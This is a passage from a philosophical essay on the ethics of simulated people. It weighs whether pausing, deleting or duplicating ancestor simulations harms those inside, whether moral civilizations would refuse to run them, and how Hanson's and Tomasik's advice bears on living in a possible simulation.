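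When that day came, Dobb could pause the machine and resume once he found more money. He could stop it and store the personoids' complete state on a disk, with no plan to run them again. He could wipe the only copy. Or, if he had been running several identical copies, he could wipe one and leave the others alone.

### What a person loses by dying

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us, because we and our death never exist at the same time. His argument seems to fit simulated people very well. If the historian studying 1914 halts a run between two steps of the program, nobody in it feels pain or fear, and nobody is left to grieve.

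Thomas Nagel replied to Epicurus in "Death" (1970) that something can be bad for us even if we never experience it as bad. A man whose friends betray him is unfortunate even if he never finds out. On Nagel's view, known as the deprivation account, death is bad because of the good things it takes away, so we should compare the life a person had with the life she would otherwise have had. If a simulated schoolteacher of thirty would have lived happily to eighty, deleting her world takes fifty good years from her, even if the deletion is painless.

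Bernard Williams put more weight on desires, arguing in *Problems of the Self* (1973) that death is bad for a person because it frustrates the desires that give her a reason to stay alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see her children grow up. Other desires depend on her being alive and don't give her such a reason, as when she wants dinner because she expects to be hungry.

Jeff McMahan, in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), also counts the future that a person loses, but he gives it less weight if her psychological ties to her future self are weak. A newborn baby who dies loses more years than anyone else, but it has hardly any memories, beliefs or plans connecting it to the adult it would have become. Suppose we multiply the years lost by the strength of these ties, using invented figures. The baby's loss is then 80 × 0.1 = 8, and the schoolteacher's is 50 × 0.8 = 40.

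### Pausing and storing

None of these accounts gives us a reason to object to a pause. If the historian halts the schoolteacher's world mid-lesson and resumes it a hundred years later, the teacher finishes her sentence and still has fifty years ahead of her, with the same plans and the same ties to her future. A pause could harm an emulated person whose daughter lives in the parent world, since she might wake to find that her daughter had died, but people in an ancestor simulation have no one outside it to lose.

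A pause does expose them to risk. If a fire or a careless colleague has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the archive each year, the schoolteacher's world has a 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, chance of surviving a century in storage. On average, she would lose about 32 of her remaining fifty years.

If the historian stores the world and never runs it again, the teacher loses as much as she would have lost by deletion, although somebody might still decide to restart it. Pausing the world on Friday and deleting the file on Monday would not clear the historian of blame. She could say that the pause was harmless and that nobody in the file was having any experiences when she deleted it, but someone who killed a patient under anaesthetic could make the same excuse. The deletion prevents the teacher from finishing her lesson, just as the killing prevents the patient from waking up.

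Out-of-date backups raise a further problem. Suppose the historian saves a run in March, deletes it in June and restarts it from the March file. The schoolteacher remembers nothing of April or May. We might say that she survived with three months of amnesia, or that the teacher who existed in June died and an earlier version of her lives on. For a backup from the night before, it hardly seems to matter which we say, since people forget whole evenings and don't think they have died. But a backup from when she was six would restore a child who might grow into someone very different.

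The historian may be able to recover the teacher even after wiping every saved state. If the program is deterministic and she has kept the starting conditions and the list of random numbers it used, she can run it again and reproduce the thirty-year-old teacher exactly. But she would have to rerun the teacher's first thirty years, including any famine in them.

### Deleting the only copy

If nobody can restore the world, all three accounts imply that deletion harms the schoolteacher, but they differ on some of her neighbours. Only Williams's account clearly implies that deletion harms the unfeeling railway planner, who has no happiness to lose. A simulated mouse loses a year or so of pleasure, but it has no long-term plans for deletion to frustrate, and McMahan would discount its loss because its ties to its future are weak.

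If frustrated desires count as harms, ending a whole world may be worse for the people in it than if each of them had died separately, at the same age, with the world continuing. A man of ninety with a week to live has almost no future to lose, but he may have spent thirty years planting an orchard for his grandchildren. An ordinary death would usually leave them alive, while deleting the world destroys them and the orchard too. Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what we value depends on our expecting other people to live on after us.

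The deprivation account has its own difficulty, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the historian deletes the run on Friday, and the university would have wiped her disk on Monday anyway, a simple comparison implies that she took only a weekend from the schoolteacher. McMahan discusses a similar case in which a bullet kills a young cavalry officer a moment before another would have killed him. Hardly anyone thinks he lost only a moment. It makes more sense to ask how long he would have lived if nobody had shot him, and how long the teacher would have lived if nobody had wiped the disk.

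This still leaves open how much life to compare the teacher's with. The most natural comparison is with the life she would have had under her world's own laws. A simulator could perhaps keep her alive for ten thousand years by editing her cells, but if that were the comparison, she might seem to lose ten thousand years even if she died in her sleep at eighty. For the copies of the German chancellor that the historian runs for ten minutes each, the natural comparison is with the rest of an ordinary life, although the historian never intended them to have it.

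### One run in a thousand

Suppose the historian runs the schoolteacher's world on a thousand computers with the same starting conditions and the same random numbers. The runs match in every detail, and she then deletes one of them.

Bostrom, in "Quantity of Experience" (2006), asked whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or only one. He called the view that there are two "Duplication" and the view that there is one "Unification". Someone who believes in Unification might compare the runs to copies of a novel. Burning one copy of *Middlemarch* destroys some paper, but Dorothea still marries Casaubon in all the others. The two views give very different totals for the teacher's lost years:

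| The historian deletes | If each run contains a separate teacher | If the runs share one teacher |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50 years lost | None |
| 999 runs | 49,950 years lost | None |
| All 1,000 runs | 50,000 years lost | 50 years lost |

Unification makes the last deletion far more serious than the others, though the historian does the same thing each time. It also implies that once she has run a famine, she could run it 999 more times without adding any pain.

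Bostrom argued for Duplication, partly because the universe may be so large that every possible human experience already occurs somewhere in it. In that case, Unification implies that torturing someone adds no pain to the universe, because a person in exactly the same state is already suffering elsewhere. Few people could accept this. A supporter of Unification could answer that the universe may not be that large, but it would be strange if we had to know the size of the universe to know whether torture made anything worse.

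Duplication also raises the problem of how to count runs. Spacecraft sometimes run the same program on three computers and follow the majority, so that a fault in one does no damage. If the historian used such a system, she might have created three schoolteachers without meaning to, and switching off the spare computers would then kill two of them. Bostrom accepted that some cases fall between one experience and two, and suggested that the number of identical experiences could be a fraction. Some answer of this kind, though odd, seems necessary if computers can be partly separate.

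The accounts of death don't settle this disagreement. If each run contains a separate teacher, the deprivation account implies that the teacher in the deleted run loses fifty years, even though the 999 others keep theirs. It is harder to tell whether deletion frustrates her desires, because she may want her pupils to do well, and the pupils who do well in the other runs are not the ones she taught.

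Derek Parfit thought that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and that it could matter just as much if a person continued in someone else's body. When the teacher is deleted, 999 women go on from exactly the point she had reached, but their later thoughts come from their own earlier thoughts, not hers. The historian could create that connection by copying the teacher's state into one of the other runs just before deleting her. This would replace every number in that run's memory with the same number. It is hard to believe that the teacher's survival depends on an operation that changes nothing, which is some reason to doubt that copying can save her, or that she needed it to survive.

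### Why research runs would rarely match

A researcher would seldom have a thousand identical runs to delete. A deterministic program gives the same output whenever it has the same inputs, so the historian, who wants to know what happens when conditions vary, would learn nothing from repeating a run except whether the hardware works. If she divided the same thousand telegrams evenly among a billion copies of the chancellor, a million identical copies would receive each telegram, and she would learn no more than if one copy had received each.

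Her runs might be identical until the Archduke's driver reaches the turning in Sarajevo. Simulating the same nineteenth century a thousand times would be wasteful, so she would probably simulate it once, save it and start every run from there. The runs would then diverge. A schoolteacher in a Bavarian village might have the same thoughts in every run until the news from Sarajevo arrived, and different ones afterward. Within a few years, there would be children in one run with no counterparts in any other.

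Unification therefore excuses very little of what the historian does. It might let her delete a run in the few days before the newspaper reaches the village, provided another run still matches it everywhere. Once two teachers have had different weeks, they have different experiences on either view. Someone who thinks a near-copy can carry on a person's life might still say that a deleted teacher loses only a week of memories, as she would if she were restored from a backup. But after twenty years, one may have lost a husband in the war and the other may have emigrated to Brazil, and neither could carry on the other's life.

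### Müller's claim that shutdown does not kill

Markus Müller, a physicist at the Institute for Quantum Optics and Quantum Information in Vienna, has a theory under which deleting even the only copy of a simulation may not deprive the people in it of anything. In *Law without law* (2019), he starts from an observer's present state and asks what she will experience next. He represents this state as a finite string of 0s and 1s that records everything she remembers and currently observes. The string is an abstract mathematical object, like a number, so a brain or a computer may represent it but doesn't bring it into existence.

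The theory then gives the chances of what comes next. Take a universal computer, one that can run any program, and consider every program whose output begins with the observer's string x. Give a program that is n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that each extra bit halves the weight, and call the total M(x). The chance that the next bit is b is then roughly

P(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x),

where xb is the string x with b added at the end. Suppose that only two programs produce x. One is 10 bits long and continues with 0, while the other is 13 bits long and continues with 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer, so the chance of 0 is 8/9. Observers will therefore usually find that their experiences follow simple laws, as if they lived in an orderly external world.

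Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, applies this to a simulated woman called Charlie, whose world runs without interference on somebody's computer. If the owner shuts it down, the pattern in the computer's memory disappears. But the simplest explanation of Charlie's memories is still the set of laws that governed her world, and those laws exist as mathematics whether or not a computer is running them. Her chances of having any particular experience next therefore stay almost exactly the same. Müller concludes that Charlie carries on in her world, "essentially unaffected" by the shutdown. By this reasoning, the number of copies doesn't matter either, and the schoolteacher would still finish her lesson if the historian deleted one or all of her thousand identical runs.

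Müller's argument applies only to a closed simulation, one that receives no information from outside after it starts. He thinks that even torture in a closed simulation would be ethically unproblematic, because the simulated world already contains that suffering as a matter of mathematics. He compares running it to watching a documentary about a war, which doesn't hurt the soldiers. In an open simulation, where programmers step in or talk to the people inside, the best explanation of those people's experiences eventually includes the programmers. The programmers' actions then affect what happens to the simulated people, and torture is a real crime. A small amount of interference may still leave a simulation effectively closed. An uncomfortable result is that the historian does nothing wrong if she starts a run and ignores its famines, but may become responsible for the people in it if she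 keeps sending them grain.

The theory makes two large assumptions, that a finite pattern captures everything that matters about an observer and that such patterns exist and follow one another without any physical world beneath them. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, sum this up as "You are an unembedded pattern." The philosopher Kelvin McQueen rejects the theory and doubts that it is coherent. He holds that observers either arise from an external physical world or exist alongside it. If observers depend on a physical world, destroying the only computer that runs the schoolteacher probably ends her.

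The most mathematically developed version of the theory also assumes that observers never forget anything, since each new state adds a bit to the old one and erases nothing. This assumption affects what the theory implies about death. In Müller's example, a meteorite is about to hit Bob, with a 99 per cent chance of killing him. His friend Alice will probably see him die, but under the theory Bob must experience something next. In the version without forgetting, he survives and remembers. Müller thinks this result probably comes from the assumption, and speculates that Bob might instead lose most of his memory and start again. If losing nearly all one's memories is as bad as dying, surviving in this way would do Bob little good.

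The theory might also fit an ancestor simulation badly. Müller expects people to go on experiencing a simulated world only if it has a short description. A world that develops from simple laws might have one, but a run that begins in June 1914, with every village, letter and childhood memory already specified, needs a very long description. Its people may therefore have less assurance of continuing to experience it than Charlie does.

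Sienicki (2024) originally presented some of these ideas as established results in *Algorithmic Idealism I*. In the August 2026 revision, Sienicki withdraws much of this and notes that the strongest theorems apply only to the version of the theory without forgetting. Sienicki also warns against drawing moral conclusions directly from the theory, because a law about which experiences are likely to come next doesn't determine who has moral status or what harms them. The revision specifically rejects the inference that ending a simulation must be harmless because the people in it might continue in some sense.

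The warning seems right, though the theory would matter morally if it were true. On the deprivation account, a teacher who goes on to live her fifty years hasn't lost them. But a simulator would need to be very confident of the theory before relying on it. If the simulator gives it a one in ten chance of being true, deleting the schoolteacher's world still carries an expected loss of 45 years for the teacher and nine-tenths of everyone else's future.

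### Making it up to them afterwards

A simulator who accepts that she has harmed people might try to compensate them. Sandberg has reportedly suggested that researchers could move simulated people they have mistreated into a pleasant simulation afterwards. This would be kinder than the afterlife Dobb considers in Lem's story, which would reward the personoids who believed in him and punish the rest. Dobb notes that he could program such an afterlife by adding more machines, but he thinks it would be a vile way to treat innocent people who are completely in his power.

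The simulator would have to decide which version of each person to move. Suppose the schoolteacher has a happy childhood, starves through a famine at forty and dies at seventy with severe dementia. The version from her deathbed may be unable to enjoy the new world. The version from before the famine would enjoy it, but she never starved, so moving her would be like paying damages to the victim's younger sister. The version from just after the famine has the best claim, though she would arrive grieving and ill. If the simulator erased her memories of the famine to help her recover, she would become much more like the version who never starved.

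People in different runs need separate compensation too. If the teacher starved in 600 of the historian's thousand runs, 600 women have lived different lives since the runs diverged, and giving one a pleasant retirement doesn't compensate the other 599. The historian would have to save a copy of each woman while she was alive. If the historian forgot, she could recreate the women by repeating the runs exactly, but unless Unification is true, this would put another 600 women through the famine.

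Even if the simulator moved the right people, a later benefit might not cancel the earlier harm. Suppose the famine lasts ten years, each worth −5 to the teacher, and she then spends a hundred years in the pleasant simulation, each worth 2. Her total is −50 + 200 = 150, so she may be glad of her life as a whole. But she would have had 200 if the simulator had given her the pleasant century without the famine.

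Seana Shiffrin (1999) described a rich man who can share his wealth with the people of a nearby island only by dropping gold cubes on them from a plane. One cube breaks an islander's arm. The islander may admit that he is better off overall, since the gold is worth millions, but Shiffrin thinks he still has a complaint because nobody asked him whether he would accept the risk. A simulator who starves people for her research has a weaker excuse than the rich man, because she could give them the pleasant century without hurting anybody.

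The historian's promise of compensation also limits what she may do with her files. The promise works only if the woman who wakes up in the pleasant simulation is the same woman who starved, which means that a person can survive as a stored file. If so, the historian can't justify deleting the file by saying that it is only data.

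## Whether moral simulators would run such experiments, and what follows for us

Suppose the historian's whole civilization came to believe that its experiments wrong the people inside them, and banned projects like hers. If every advanced civilization did the same, nobody would run simulations like our world, and we could be fairly confident that we don't live in one. This is one way Bostrom's abstention alternative could be true.

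### How complete the refusal would have to be

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom speculates that advanced civilizations might all come to see ancestor simulations as unethical because of the suffering in them. He thinks this would not be enough to prevent the simulations unless the civilizations also enforced a ban. In his formula, a civilization counts as interested in running simulations if even a few of its members have the desire and the means, and a single wealthy historian who escaped the ban could still run a million of them.

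Suppose, as before, that one civilization in ten becomes posthuman. Bostrom's formula then gives these results:

| Posthuman civilizations that run ancestor simulations | Simulations that each of them runs | Fraction of people who are simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 million | 99.9 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 91 per cent |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 9 per cent |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 billion | 99 per cent |

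If a moral campaign persuaded 99 of every 100 interested civilizations to stop, we would move from the first row to the second, and most people would still be simulated. The campaign would then have to persuade 99 of every 100 remaining civilizations to reduce the simulated share to 9 per cent. Even then, the few that held out could raise it back to 99 per cent by running a thousand times as many simulations.

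A partial refusal would also change who the simulators are. Suppose that 99 of every 100 interested civilizations are conscientious and one is callous. If they all run a million simulations, about 1 per cent of people live under callous simulators. If the conscientious ones stop, that figure rises to about 91 per cent. Someone wondering where she is should then think it much more likely that she is in one of the callous civilization's simulations, even though that civilization simulates no more people than before and treats them no worse.

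Turchin and colleagues point out that aliens might simulate people like us even if their own history had no such people, just as we make computer games about dragons. So even if all our descendants refused on ethical grounds to run simulations, others might still simulate us. Turchin and colleagues add that an infinite universe would contain many different approaches to simulation, and by Bostrom's formula a few unscrupulous simulators could be enough for simulated people to outnumber unsimulated ones. However, an infinite universe would also contain infinitely many unsimulated people, so the odds that we are simulated depend on how common unscrupulous simulators are, not just on whether some exist.

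Harris defends abstention by appealing to self-interest. If Greene is right that running simulations puts a civilization at risk of termination, every civilization has a reason not to run them, and this might persuade even simulators with no moral objections. But *The Simulation Argument*, Bostrom's annotated list, notes that civilizations would have to abstain with almost no exceptions. Most people like us could still be simulated if a tiny fraction of civilizations cared more about simulations than about their own safety, or if individuals occasionally ran them against their civilization's interests.

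### Whether advanced societies would refuse

Dainton's *Innocence Lost* (2002) doubts that ethical scruples would prevent our descendants from running simulations. Dainton thinks they might well refuse to create worlds of endless, pointless torment. But an ancestor simulation would also contain all the happiness in history, and most people are glad to have existed. He wonders whether it might even be immoral not to create one. Bostrom notes that we tend to consider the human race's existence very valuable, so it isn't obvious that creating another human race would be wrong.

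This argument works best for people who judge a world by its overall balance of happiness and misery. A society that thought simulators could wrong even people who are glad to be alive might refuse to run ancestor simulations, or might run a history with less disease. So what advanced societies would do depends partly on their moral views, and Dainton admits he can only guess.

Dainton considers the objection that a simulated life is worth less than a real one, and is therefore wrong to impose on anybody. He replies that a somewhat less valuable life can still be well worth living, and he doubts that simulated lives need be less valuable. Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give you any life you wanted, and thought few people would plug in permanently, because the machine would be living their lives for them. Dainton points out that the machine would do this only if its program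 dictated what people think and decide. The people in the historian's simulation make their own decisions and live among others who do the same. She needs them to, because she is studying their decisions.

Dainton takes deception more seriously. Anyone who runs an ancestor simulation deceives billions of people for thousands of years of their time. He thinks some simulators might refuse to do this, while others might decide that the gift of life outweighs the deception.

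This objection hardly applies to someone who deceives only herself. Dainton imagines a tired worker in the twenty-second century who spends a couple of days in the Napoleonic Wars, believing throughout that she was born in the eighteenth century. She is not a simulated person, but days spent this way could outnumber real ones. If each person in ten thousand generations of ten billion people spent one such day in the year 2002, they would spend 100 trillion days there in total, about fifty times as many as people really lived through in that year. A civilization could therefore avoid wronging simulated people by never creating any, and still produce enough virtual experience to make us wonder whether our world is real.

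Future societies might ban lifelike simulations for a more selfish reason, so that their members could be confident they were not living in one. Dainton doubts that such a ban would work. The public and the entertainment industry would oppose it, and most people would not see the point of a ban until they had tried the technology, by which time billions of simulations would already exist. The ban would also have to last indefinitely, and no generation can guarantee that later ones will keep it.

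Jenkins used trends in medical research ethics to predict that a future society would overcome any ethical or legal obstacles to running simulations. But the history of medical research could also support the opposite prediction, because the rules on consent have become much stricter since the Nuremberg trials. Since 1996, American regulations have made an exception that lets doctors test some emergency treatments on patients who are too ill to consent. The historian can't ask her subjects for consent either, but those patients must stand to benefit from the treatment, and the people in her simulated famines gain nothing from her research. Greene seems right to doubt that anyone can predict posthuman morality from such trends.

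Civilizations might also abstain for non-moral reasons. Bostrom suggests that posthumans might be too intelligent to learn anything from ancestor simulations, or might find entertainment an inefficient source of pleasure compared with stimulating their brains' reward centres directly. He concludes that if civilizations do abstain, posthuman societies must be very unlike ours, with hardly any wealthy, independent people who have human desires and are free to act on them. Simulators who merely lost interest would have no moral reason to keep existing simulations running.

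We can make slightly better predictions about the next few decades. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) forecasts how many "digital minds" people will create by 2050. These are AI systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and general intelligence. One category is "simulants", which would live in simulated environments for entertainment, art or research. Shiller assumes that simulants would run continuously and gives them a "mindedness" score of 0.87 out of 1, among the highest of any category. The score measures how many mind-like traits a system displays, not whether it is conscious.

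Shiller calls simulants "highly speculative" because they meet no obvious need and might be controversial. They contribute little to the median forecast, but they could become the largest group of digital minds if people found enough uses for them. The median forecast for all digital minds in 2050 is about 1.3 billion, and the mean is about 12 billion. Unlikely scenarios with enormous numbers of digital minds raise the mean, and simulants are among the main contributors to those numbers.

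Shiller doesn't expect a shortage of computing power to be the main limit on how many simulants we create. The number would then depend mostly on whether people want them and are willing to tolerate them. This is limited evidence about ancestor simulations, since a simulant need not copy a human brain or live through anyone's history. But it suggests that a civilization like ours could have the means to create simulated societies before it agreed on whether it should.

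### Simulators who may be simulated

Bostrom gives a reason why even selfish simulators might behave well. No simulators can be sure that they are at the basement level, which nobody simulates, so they all have to consider that more powerful simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds and perhaps in an afterlife. Even the people at the basement level have this reason to be good. Bostrom thinks that this gives everybody else more reason to be good too, in "a truly virtuous circle".

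Suppose the historian values her study at 1 and sees a 10 per cent chance that she has simulators who would punish her cruelty with a penalty worth −100. The expected penalty is −10, so she should give up the study. But her simulators might instead reward obedience, or be studying what historians do with absolute power and have no wish to interfere. If she thinks they are just as likely to impose the same penalty for abandoning an interesting experiment, the two risks cancel out.

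The circle also depends on what simulators expect of one another. If they all expect their own simulators to judge them morally, each has a reason to treat simulated people well, and perhaps to punish cruelty among them. But if none expects to be judged, they lack this reason, and nothing in the arrangement would lead them to start expecting it. Punishing people may also spoil a simulator's data, unless she waits until they die and punishes saved copies of them. Bostrom says only that a universal ethical rule might arise from the expectation of judgement. Even if it did, we would not know whether our own simulators had thought of it or believed it.

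*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a later paper on Bostrom's list, develops a similar idea. According to the summary in *The Simulation Argument*, there may be norms based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", which could include simulators and other superhuman beings. We may then have moral and prudential reasons to create superintelligent AI that respects those norms. But norms that suit the host need not protect us. For example, simulators might agree never to interfere with one another's experiments, which would make it harder to rescue the people inside them.

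### What our own restraint would show

If we ever run ancestor simulations ourselves, Bostrom thinks we will have to conclude that we are simulated, because we will have strong evidence against both extinction and abstention. Greene's Margaret case suggests that the reverse also holds, since her restraint would be evidence that she was the original. If our civilization became able to run ancestor simulations and decided not to, that would likewise be some evidence that we are not simulated.

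The strength of this evidence depends on what we already thought other civilizations might do. Suppose we first think it equally likely that half of all posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations and that practically none do. Nearly everyone is simulated in the first case and hardly anyone in the second, so our chance of being simulated starts at about 50 per cent. If we then refrain from running simulations, and our civilization is typical, it becomes twice as likely that practically none run them as that half do. Our chance of being simulated falls to about 33 per cent.

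But suppose the choice is between one civilization in a hundred running such simulations and practically none. Ninety-nine in a hundred would refrain even if the first figure were correct, so our own restraint is weak evidence. It lowers our chance of being simulated by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Yet if one civilization in a hundred runs a million simulations, nearly everyone is simulated.

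Margaret's restraint is stronger evidence than ours because the original Margaret has the same reasons as her copies. Our restraint would be comparable evidence only if our simulators were people like us, simulating their own past. If aliens are simulating us, we may learn nothing about their reasons from our own reasons for refraining. Our simulators might also have made us lose interest in simulations to save computing power, in which case we should expect to see such restraint in a simulation.

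Our restraint wouldn't make careless simulators treat us any better either. If Greene is right about nested simulations, our restraint might remove one of their reasons for ending our world, but they could still end it once they had their data. Our restraint would matter most to the people we might otherwise have created, because it would spare them whatever harm our experiments would have done, whether or not we are simulated ourselves.

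It is also unclear which of Bostrom's alternatives we should hope for. He says we may hope that we are simulated, since that makes it less likely that civilizations like ours nearly always die out before becoming posthuman. But if simulators usually end a simulation before its people become posthuman, he thinks our best hope is that posthuman civilizations choose not to run such simulations.

### Hanson's advice

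In "How to Live in a Simulation" (2001), the economist Robin Hanson asked how we should behave if we might be simulated. His recommendations, which Dainton quotes, include caring less about others, living more for today, being entertaining and praiseworthy, and keeping the famous people around us happy. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Tomasik 2016) quotes Hanson's reason for living for today, which is that few simulations may last through all of human history. If we might be in a simulation, our world is more likely to end soon than we would otherwise think.

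This is a reason to give less weight to distant benefits. If the world has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, a benefit due in twenty years keeps about 82 per cent of its expected value. If the chance is 10 per cent a year, it keeps only about 12 per cent. Someone who believed the higher figure might sensibly put less into her pension and spend more on a holiday. But this gives her no reason to put her own pleasures ahead of other people's needs. A meal tonight does a hungry stranger just as much good if the world ends next year, so she could equally well spend the money on feeding him.

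The advice to care less about others makes more sense if other people might not be real. Hanson describes a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, run so that one person from the future can attend. At first it contains only the people in the building and perhaps a few visible from it. If the visitor goes for a walk, the simulators may delete the other guests and create people for the street instead. Someone in a simulation like this might be wrong to think there are hungry people in other countries.

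Even so, this possibility should make only a small difference to how we treat people. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that she is simulated and a 10 per cent chance that, if she is, the strangers she meets have no experiences. The chance that any given stranger has no experiences is then 2.5 per cent, so on this basis she should give his interests 97.5 per cent of the weight she gives her own. If he is simulated but has experiences, his being simulated gives her no reason to care less about him.

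The advice to be entertaining has a different problem, since it suits only simulators who are watching for fun. The historian wants people to behave as they would have in 1914, and a village putting on a show for her would ruin her results. Dainton thinks that knowing how likely we are to be simulated would be useless unless we also knew what kind of simulation we were in and what its simulators wanted. He doubts that anyone could follow all of Hanson's advice at once, and suspects that trying might make a person obnoxious enough to hasten the end.

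He also notes that the simulation hypothesis may console people who regret their past actions, because the consequences may not have been real. But since we can't be sure that we are simulated, and simulations come in different forms, he thinks it would clearly be wrong to stop considering the consequences of our actions. He worries more about future political leaders. People with unusually interesting lives have more reason than most to suspect that they are simulated, because more people might want to experience those lives. A president who concluded that her country wasn't real could do great harm if she was wrong.

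### Helping people now or in the far future

Tomasik also starts from the idea that simulations may be short, but concludes that this gives us more reason to help others in the near term. He is responding to people who think the next few billion years could contain so many minds that our effects on anyone alive today hardly matter by comparison. His examples concern animals. Someone could replace lawns with gravel so that fewer insects live and suffer there, or spread the idea that it is wrong to simulate ecosystems in detail, which might prevent suffering long after that person's death.

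If our descendants or other civilizations run many simulations of worlds like ours, many of those simulations may contain copies of you. Tomasik uses "copy" to mean anything whose decisions exactly mirror yours. If you help those around you, your copies do the same in their simulations, which multiplies the good you do. If you work for the far future, your copies do too, but most of them achieve little because their worlds will soon end.

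Tomasik compares the two kinds of help using five quantities:

- E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the near term.
- N is the amount that an average civilization will later produce with its computers.
- F is the fraction of N that goes into simulating whole planets at about our stage of history.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of experience in the far future, where it may be more intense and easier to control.
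- D is a discount for how hard it is to influence the far future at all.

For each unsimulated planet like ours, near-term help can reach the experience on the planet itself, E, and the experience on its simulated counterparts, N × F. Far-future help can reach N, which we multiply by T and D. The value of far-future help divided by the value of near-term help is therefore

(N × T × D) / (E + N × F) = (T × D) / (E/N + F).

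Tomasik sets T at 10,000, to allow for a small chance that some future minds will have extremely intense experiences. He sets D at 1/1,000, partly because it is hard to know whether an action will have good effects in the far future and later generations may undo them. He sets F at one in a million, assuming that one part in 10,000 of future experience occurs in ancestor simulations and that 1 per cent of those simulate our period.

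If there were no simulations, F would be 0 and the ratio would be T × D × N/E. Tomasik thinks E/N may be less than 10⁻³⁰, which would make far-future help at least 10³¹ times as valuable. If F is one in a million, E/N is too small to matter, and the ratio is 10,000 × 0.001 / 0.000001, or 10 million. Far-future help is still far more valuable, but its advantage is at least 10²⁴ times smaller than it would be without simulations.

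The result depends heavily on these guesses. Someone who thinks that future experiences will be no more intense or controllable than ours should set T at 1. If she also thinks that 1 per cent of future experience will go into simulating planets like ours, the ratio is 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, and near-term help is ten times as valuable as far-future help. Tomasik expects far-future help to remain more valuable, but thinks it is too early to be sure.

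His argument doesn't require us to think that we are probably simulated. If there were only a 1 per cent chance that F is as high as one in a million, and practically no simulations otherwise, the ratio would rise to about a billion, which is still tiny compared with 10³¹. He also gets the same formula for someone who doesn't think of her copies' choices as her own, by multiplying the value of far-future help by the chance that she is on an unsimulated planet.

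Some near-term efforts to reduce suffering might backfire if we are in a simulation. If simulators have to compute every animal's nervous system, then reducing the number of wild animals would save computing power, which they might use to simulate more planets. Tomasik worries that if 10 per cent fewer animals led to 10 per cent more simulations, there would be almost as much suffering as before. But simulators doing research might already have all the simulations they needed, and might use the spare computing power for something that involved less suffering.

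Tomasik's argument gives more weight to near-term help only if simulated people and animals matter. If they didn't, we would remove N × F from the formula, since help that reached only them would count for nothing. But we would also remove most of N, because Tomasik expects most far-future minds to be digital too.
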